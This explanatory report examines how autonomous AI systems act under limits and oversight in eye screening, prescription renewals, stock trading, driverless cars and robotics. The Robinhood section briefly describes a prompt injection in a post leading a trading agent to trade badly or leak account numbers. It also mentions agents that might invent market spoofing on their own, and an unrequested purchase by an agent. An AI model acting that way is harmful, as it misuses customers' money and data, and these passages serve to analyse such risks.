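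Autonomous eye screening software can make a diagnosis. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. The device can't prescribe anything, though it may fail to detect the disease.

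The FDA sets limits on such devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer has to specify which patients and equipment the device is for and show that it works under those conditions. IDx-DR was for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it worked with one model of camera. In the manufacturer's trial of 900 people, it detected about 87% of cases and cleared about 91% of people without the disease, exceeding its targets of 85% and 82.5%. A later change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new review, unless the FDA has approved a plan for that change in advance.

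Utah is collecting much of its evidence after patients have started using the system. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that little evidence of Doctronic's performance existed before launch. Advance review by doctors partly makes up for this while it lasts. An AI that relies on conversation is also harder to test than one that reads eye photographs, because patients can describe the same symptom in many ways or leave it out. Utah's drug lists and required referrals limit what the AI can do with a misleading answer, much as a medical device's intended use does.

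### Who can still catch a mistake?

A wrong entry in a medical record can spread. If an AI system's summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a clinician copies it into the chart, every later reader may repeat the mistake. A wrong prescription can cause harm more directly. The Utah memorandum warns of bleeding from blood thinners, especially when a patient has recently started taking aspirin or ibuprofen, and of abnormal salt levels in the blood from diuretics.

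In a hospital, a pharmacist usually checks the order, and a nurse checks the patient and the dose before giving the drug. When someone renews a prescription from home, there is no nurse, so the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop the renewal. Utah requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI and to give them a direct line to its doctors. But a pharmacist often works from a record of past prescriptions, as the AI does, and neither can notice a diagnosis missing from that record.

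Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and they may notice a side effect before anyone else does. They also supply most of the AI's information. Expired prescriptions have traditionally brought patients in for visits, which give doctors another chance to catch problems. Stanford Law School warns that automated renewals could remove those visits. Metformin, a common diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. If a patient doesn't think to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI may renew the old dose, and the pharmacist may see that it matches the last prescription and fill it.

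## What can AI systems do in financial markets?

Financial markets have for decades let software trade without a person approving each order. Trading programs choose what to buy or sell, when, at what price and on which exchange. Most of them are not language models. Many follow fixed rules, such as selling a large holding in small pieces so that the sale doesn't push the price down. Others use statistical models to predict prices a moment ahead. The fastest react within millionths of a second, far quicker than a language model can produce an answer.

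AI systems' share of the market depends on how they are defined, because almost every order in American shares now passes through software at some stage, if only to pick an exchange. As an indication of scale, the brokerage Knight Capital generally accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, according to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American securities markets. One of Knight's automated systems alone accounted for 1% or more.

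### One order and its limits

Suppose a brokerage's program is meant to order 500 shares at $40 each, for a total of $20,000. A fault adds three zeros to the share count, and the order becomes 500,000 shares for $20 million.

Before the order reaches an exchange, it has to pass the broker's own checks, which the SEC's market access rule makes compulsory in the United States. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The $20 million order should therefore fail on size, or on price if the fault had changed the price to $400 instead.

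A repeated order is harder to catch because each copy looks normal. If the program sends the correct order for 500 shares a thousand times in a second, only a check on duplicates or on the running total will stop the copies. The rule covers both checks and keeps the financial ones under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's software can't loosen them.

If bad orders get through anyway, the broker can use an off switch to stop the program and cancel any orders still waiting, though the switch can't reverse completed trades. The market access rule doesn't mention an off switch by name, but the SEC later faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its system when it malfunctioned.

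The exchanges have limits of their own. American markets set a price band for each share around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side for most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. There were four market-wide halts in March 2020.

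These limits concern amounts, prices and speed. None of them would stop a normal-sized order at the market price for shares in a company about to go bankrupt.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's order router, the program that sent its orders to exchanges, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

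The SEC traced the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

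Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, about 100 shares at a time, so a limit on the size of each order wouldn't have stopped them. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault quickly, but Knight had no such check. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but hadn't connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, together more than 3,000 times the limit.

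Knight's staff had chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

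The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first case under the market access rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rule had been in force for about a year when the router failed, but it could protect the market only if Knight built the checks it required.

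Knight's router did not use AI. A language model would make different mistakes, such as misreading a customer's instruction, but a cap on total orders works the same way whatever the cause of the error.

### Robinhood lets customers' agents trade

In May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage app popular with small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice, including Claude and ChatGPT. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. But the agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, holdings and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

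In September Robinhood announced agents that work inside its own app. Robinhood (2026) says that these agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default, and that the customer can change this at any time. For agents that customers connect themselves, approval appears to depend more on the customer's instructions, since Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. The in-app setting is the firmer safeguard because software enforces it.

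| Robinhood product | What the agent can read | What it can use | Does a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading through the customer's own agent | All the customer's Robinhood accounts | Money in the agent account | Depends on the customer's instructions to the agent |
| Trading through an agent in the app | The customer's portfolio and market data | Money in the agent account | Yes, unless the customer turns approval off |
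| Credit card for agents | One virtual card | Up to a limit the customer sets | Only if the customer chooses it |

Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out on a schedule or around the clock. Its October product page, *Put institutional power to work*, listed them as coming soon. Robinhood's example is a strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Customers can't approve trades while asleep, so anyone who wants to use Loops this way has a reason to turn approval off.

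The number of users is growing quickly from a low base. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when the company had 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had one. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood had roughly 29 million customers that week, so about one in 190 had an agent account. It also reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents.

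The sums in agent accounts are still small. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, told investors on 27 October that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That is about $1,700 per account, or less if many customers joined in October, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. An older Robinhood service that manages portfolios automatically for a fee already had $1.6 billion in April.

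Robinhood announced that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, and looking up a share price counts as using a tool. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" that often, but 30 million trades a day would mean 200 for every customer with an agent account. That is implausible given that some customers use their agents mainly for research, as a Robinhood executive told The Information.

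### A $1,000 agent account

A customer with $80,000 in an ordinary Robinhood account might put $1,000 into an agent account and turn approval off. If the agent spends it all on shares in a company that goes bankrupt, the customer loses the $1,000 but keeps the $80,000. The separate account limits the customer's losses, which Knight's unconnected limit failed to do for Knight.

The agent could also lose most of the money gradually, without making any single obvious mistake. Suppose it buys and sells the full balance once each trading day and loses 0.2% each time to the gap between buying and selling prices. After a year of 252 trading days, about $604 of the $1,000 would be left (1,000 × 0.998²⁵²), even if share prices had not moved. The customer would be notified of each trade, but the notifications probably wouldn't show how the losses were adding up.

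Losses on some products might exceed $1,000. The service began with shares only and soon added options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. Robinhood warns in its general disclosures that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. A firm cap on losses therefore depends on which kinds of trade the agent may make, as well as how much money is in the account.

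The $1,000 limit doesn't protect information. An agent with read access to every account can see the $80,000 and the customer's full trading history. Data sent to the company that runs the AI model leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that company's terms. Disconnecting the agent stops further trading but doesn't bring the data back. The risk grows if the agent also reads news and social media, as Robinhood's sample prompts suggest. A prompt injection hidden in a post could make the agent place a bad trade or, if it can send email, pass on account numbers.

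### Who is responsible for an agent's trade?

Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade, including those the agent places without asking. Roberts reports that the company regards acting on an agent's suggestion as similar to asking the internet or a friend. That comparison is weak for an agent that trades, since friends can't usually place orders in someone else's account.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages, has been more cautious. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that their decisions become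 hard to audit. The law firm Orrick (2026) lists other concerns from the report, including leaks of sensitive data, agents that know too little for complex tasks, and "misaligned reward functions". A reward function is the measure of success that a system learns to maximise. An agent that maximised monthly profit, for example, might choose trades that earn a little in most months but lose everything in a crash.

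The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them. Robinhood does some of this. It separates the accounts, and if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This can help settle a dispute, but only after the trade has gone through. Robinhood's disclosures state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents.

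The customer's agreement with Robinhood may not settle the legal question either. Lawyers writing on LexBlog say that if an agent's recommendations count as investment advice, the law has to treat someone as the adviser, which could be the company that built the agent, the platform or a firm that licenses it. They see a similar problem with market manipulation. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it, to mislead other traders about demand. If an agent develops this tactic by itself, it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but the lawyers doubt that this settles the matter for a customer whose agent makes its own plans.

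### When many agents make the same trade

An account limit also can't prevent harm from many accounts acting together. Roberts suggests that agents might confer and move into or out of an investment all at once. Agents that run on the same model, with the same data and similar instructions, could also reach the same decision without conferring.

Suppose 100,000 customers have $1,000 agent accounts, each with $200 in the same small company, and all have told their agents to sell if the price falls 5%. When it does, the agents try to sell $20 million of shares within moments. If investors normally trade $10 million of that company's shares in a day, the price will probably drop further and may set off other agents told to sell at a 10% fall. Each order is small, within its account's limit, and would pass a broker's ordinary check on size. A price band would pause trading for five minutes, but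 the agents would still have the same instructions when it resumed.

Some features of Robinhood's service make such similarity more likely. The app offers a short list of models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of 2026, so many customers will probably choose it. The agents also get the same market data by default. Robinhood's example of a Loop checks the market every morning, and if thousands of customers copied it, their agents might place orders at about the same time.

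But customers give their agents different goals, and agents told to buy when prices fall would steady the market. People can also herd without AI. In January 2021 small investors, many of them encouraging each other online, drove shares in the video-game retailer GameStop from under $20 to more than $400. Agents could make such episodes faster, and there would be no public discussion beforehand for regulators to notice.

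For now, Robinhood's agents could disrupt trading in small companies' shares but are unlikely to disrupt the whole market. Their accounts together hold an amount equal to about 4% of the $6.65 billion in positions that Knight built up in 45 minutes. Banks and investment funds control far more money, so the risk would be greater if many of them relied on the same few models, a concern the Bank of England raised in April 2025.

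### From money to physical effects

Trading affects the physical world mostly through other people's decisions. Someone whose agent loses their savings may have to put off repairing a roof. A company whose share price collapses may find it harder to raise money for a factory. Knight ran short of capital after its loss and merged with another firm within a year. Robinhood plans to let agents trade futures, which include contracts on goods such as oil and wheat, but accounts of this size would have almost no influence on those prices.

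Purchases have a more direct effect. Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched together with agent trading, lets an agent shop with a virtual card that has its own spending limit. In one of the company's examples, a customer tells the agent to buy new trainers when the price drops below $300. The agent places the order, a warehouse worker packs the shoes and a courier delivers them. Neither worker needs to know that software made the purchase. An agent can also pay people directly to do physical work.

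The card gives an agent less access to information than a trading account does, since by default the agent can't see the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account. A spending limit would also have capped the cost of an error like the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator. But the limit doesn't restrict what the agent buys. Robinhood suggests using the card to buy a dog toy for up to $30, or a website domain. An attacker who had taken over the agent could use a similar sum to register a web address that imitates a bank's.

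## How much authority does a driverless car have?

A driverless taxi steers, brakes and accelerates on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. People decide where and in what conditions it may drive, but nobody approves its individual movements within those limits. Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest American operator, provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

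### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car is following a cyclist who is about to reach a parked van. The car's software has to go through four steps:

1. **Sense.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) scan the street. The software combines their data, identifies the van and the cyclist, and finds the car's own position on a detailed stored map.
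2. **Predict.** The cyclist might stop behind the van or swing out around it. The software estimates how likely each movement is.
3. **Plan.** It compares paths the car could take over the next few seconds, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably quick.
4. **Steer.** A controller turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

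The car's computer repeats this cycle many times a second, so if the cyclist suddenly brakes, the plan changes almost at once. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps, which makes the boundaries between them less clear.

A fault at any step can make the car move dangerously. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone (a sensing error), had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning error), or both.

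### Why nobody approves each manoeuvre

At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second. If a remote employee needed five seconds to look at the camera images and approve a manoeuvre, the car would travel 145 metres in that time. A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road can stop in about 60 metres. It could therefore stop for an obstacle 100 metres ahead if it braked immediately, but would hit it at full speed if it waited for approval.

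A faster connection would barely reduce the delay, because most of it comes from the person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote staff at 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

| Source of delay | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to a US centre and back (0.3 seconds) | 3 metres | 9 metres |
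| Signal to a centre abroad and back (0.5 seconds) | 6 metres | 15 metres |
| An attentive driver's reaction (about 1.5 seconds) | 17 metres | 44 metres |
| A remote employee's approval (5 seconds) | 56 metres | 145 metres |

Waymo would need far more staff if remote assistants had to approve its cars' decisions. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If half the cars were on the road and each needed approval only once every ten seconds, each assistant would have to make about two decisions a second.

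A driverless vehicle has to be able to make itself safe without help, because stopping in a freeway lane to wait for an answer is also hazardous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### What Waymo's remote staff can do

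Remote assistants respond to requests from the car. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about their remote staff, Waymo said its assistants don't continuously watch any vehicle. When the car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to the next available assistant with the right training. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, but the car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the issue before the assistant replies.

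The car can also reject a human assistant's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software makes the decision with advice from a person, which reverses the usual roles described for other AI systems.

Waymo says its staff can't steer or drive a car remotely. The one partial exception is a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

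Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. When a May Mobility car proposes a manoeuvre outside its normal driving behaviour, staff can approve it. Approving single actions is practical in such cases because the car can usually wait for an answer.

An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidelines. But Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request help, or to describe any incidents in which remote advice played a part, because it considers this information confidential. So it is hard to judge how much the service depends on its remote staff. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" rather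 than autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

### Permits, maps and police orders

Waymo needs California's permission before its cars can carry passengers in the state. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit that specifies where the cars may drive. Until November 2025, the permit limited them mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News. The DMV then enlarged the area, but Waymo still needed approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, before it could start service in San Diego.

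Waymo sets further limits through its maps and software. A car's operational design domain is the full set of places and conditions in which it may drive, which can include types of road, speeds and weather. According to NHTSA, after a problem with flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

Under rules that California adopted in 2026, emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the operator an electronic order. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 2.2 miles in that time. If a car violates the order, the operator may face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to Sierra Daily News.

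Police officers at the scene can take over the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who reached the driver's seat of a Waymo in about 30 seconds. With help from Waymo's staff, the officer then took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and move the car into a garage. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that emergency crews had to move two of its cars by hand during an outage in San Francisco.

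An officer using hand signals has less certain control, because the signals work only if the software recognises and obeys them. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars that had stopped for an officer's hand signals did not always stay stopped. The officers had legal authority over the cars but could not reliably exercise it from the kerb.

### When a person is still the driver

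Many ordinary cars can also steer and brake by themselves for long stretches. A driver-assistance system might keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. That person generally remains legally responsible for the driving.

A driver-assistance system doesn't wait for approval of each movement, and its safety depends on a person who can intervene within a second or two. At 65 miles an hour, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 44 metres before reacting, and one who has been looking at a phone will travel further. Long periods without trouble make it harder to stay alert, so a system that rarely fails may get less careful supervision than one that fails often.

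Passengers in a Waymo have no duty to watch the road. The company has to build a car that can handle its own failures, and it answers to regulators when the car can't handle them. California's new rules also let police cite a driverless car for a traffic violation, which had been difficult because there was no driver to ticket.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

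The two rates come from different kinds of records. Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, Waymo uses police reports and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments:

- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
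- It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.

The second adjustment favours Waymo, but it explains only a small part of the difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures how the cars affect road safety as it is now, not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

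There is also too little evidence to compare death rates reliably. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, 271 million miles would lead to only three or four deaths.

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and their data online, so others can check the calculations. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company's openness because it supports independent research. Reimer told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from earlier years may not apply to the cars now on the road. He also thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for their use to expand.

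The evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets is strong, since the difference is large and appears in all five areas. The evidence is much weaker for freeways, because the human figures exclude freeway crashes and because speeding past road workers without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

### Off the freeways

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 for driving into construction zones, a problem the company had already tried to fix. In April, cars in Phoenix had driven past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. After seven more entries near San Francisco in May, Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 cars. It carried out the recall by sending new software to every driverless car between 16 and 29 June. Waymo also gave remote staff more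 ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and it gradually resumed freeway rides for passengers from late July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight cases of its cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

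Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV responded by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the repeated entries into closed lanes were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in them (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

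The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel and kept offering rides on city streets.

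On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. It had already corrected the fault with police hand signals through a software update. It had no permanent fix for the fault with closed lanes, so in the interim it removed the cars' ability to use freeways. This is a firmer limit than the DMV's order alone, because a car that can't use freeways can't break the order by mistake. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported on 30 November that the cars were still off the freeways.

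The ban is consistent with the safety record, because a fleet can have few crashes overall and still make one kind of mistake often enough to endanger road workers. Regulators can also withdraw authority for one kind of road and leave the rest in place. California and Waymo had both restricted freeway driving in May, but the cars returned with a fix that turned out to be inadequate. A stricter test before they returned might have prevented the autumn incidents.

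### One fault, thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share most of their software, so a fault in one is usually present in the others. In the June recall, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars had the defect. Human drivers have different habits and experience, and most will probably handle a confusing row of cones correctly, but seven cars with the same software may all make the same mistake.

Rare faults also become regular events in a large fleet. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous manoeuvre per million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would make that manoeuvre about once in 77 years. Waymo's cars were covering more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so the fleet would make it about four times a week. Waymo can notice such a pattern quickly and correct every car within days, which isn't possible with human drivers.

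But an update that reaches every car doesn't always work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

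A software fault can affect the whole fleet, but it can't spread to machines that the software doesn't control. Waymo's driving system sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor of the car it is installed in. A driverless car can kill someone or block a fire engine, but only if they are on the same road. The system can't open a water valve, renew a prescription or buy shares, because nobody has given it a connection or a credential for any of those things, and better driving software wouldn't change that. The limits of an agent with a web browser are much less predictable, and engineers can connect a general-purpose model to many kinds of machine.

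## What can general-purpose AI models do with robots?

Most of the world's robots do not run on a general-purpose AI model. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Most of them weld, paint or lift by repeating motions that an engineer programmed. If a car door arrives a few centimetres out of place, a welding arm welds the wrong spot or stops. Some arms use cameras to find parts, but the camera software usually does nothing else.

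General-purpose models mostly run newer machines, including some humanoids, and nobody publishes a reliable count of the machines they run. Market researchers estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids in 2025. 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. More than 60% were for research and education, and less than 20% were for production work. The world therefore probably has tens of thousands of humanoids. Even 50,000 would be about one for every 90 industrial robots, and many humanoids follow programmed routines or are operated by a person with a remote control.

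### From an instruction to a moving hand

A robot has to correct its movements far faster than a large model can produce an answer, so developers divide the work between models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoids use two, one to plan the task and another to turn the plan into movement commands.

Google DeepMind (2026) had Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf. To do a task like this, the planning model uses the request and the camera images to break the job into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can. In the design that Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planning model sends each step to the motion model as an ordinary sentence and estimates from the images whether the step has worked.

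The motion model, known as a vision-language-action model (VLA), combines that sentence with the latest images and outputs movements, such as bringing the right hand ten centimetres forward and closing the fingers. A low-level controller then works out how hard each motor should push. It adjusts the motors without involving the planning model, typically reading the angle of every joint hundreds of times a second to keep the arm on course and the robot upright.

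Google decides who can use each of its robotics models. In July 2026 it opened its planning model to outside developers but gave its motion models only to early-access partners. A developer with only the planning model still needs a robot and a motion model from another source.

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on where engineers connect it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models from several companies. In a simulated kitchen, the models had to use a robot arm for jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models themselves chose each movement of the arm's hand, the best one completed only 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none.

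Success rose sharply when a pretrained motion model called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did even better on its own, because the language models overrode good proposals. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Language models seem to help most on tasks the motion model hasn't learned. Testing a language model by itself can therefore understate what it could do with a good controller.

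### Delay, touch and training data

Balancing a legged robot by directly commanding its joints would take about one command every 12 milliseconds. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers had to pause the simulation while each model worked, because the robot would otherwise have fallen before the first command arrived. A robot arm bolted to a bench can wait for its next command, so slow models are already more practical in laboratories and light manufacturing.

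Delay also affects planning. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planning model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds when picking out a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. If the coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, that is about 29 millilitres too much or too little.

People can feel whether a light bulb's thread has caught, but many robots have little or no sense of touch. The robot's hand also often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own results for the Apollo robot with five-fingered hands. Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 40% at a task with a ziplock bag. Limited touch sensing may explain part of the gap between the two bulb tasks, but screwing a bulb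 in also takes more precise alignment.

Better training can partly make up for a robot's lack of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he wrongly expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, by training them on more demonstrations.

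Those demonstrations take a lot of human time. Language models learn largely from text that people had already written, but someone has to create most robot training data by steering a robot through the task hundreds of times. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations of a single task take ten hours. The resulting model may still fail in a different kitchen. 虎嗅网 reports that leading motion models score above 97% on a standard set of fixed scenes, while two models tested on more varied sets scored 47.4 and 53.9. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, but the gap is large.

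### Packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz

The best public result from a working factory came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable motion model. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The Apollo 2 robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins to the matching containers in the order the line needed them. A planning model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

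If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, and failures are independent, the chance of packing 50 in a row without a failure is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. On average, two of the 50 would fail. A robot packing one bracket a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. To have a 95% chance of packing 50 in a row, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per bracket.

If one awkward bracket caused most of the failures, more than 13% of the robot's runs would be perfect, but some would go very badly. The effect of a failure also depends on whether the robot detects it. A robot that detects a dropped bracket and picks up another loses a few seconds, but if it puts the wrong bracket in a container without detecting the error, a worker down the line has to catch it.

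Google did not say how many attempts the 96% is based on, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would be between roughly 95% and 97%. Without the robot's speed, nobody outside the project can tell whether the robot would be cheaper than a person.

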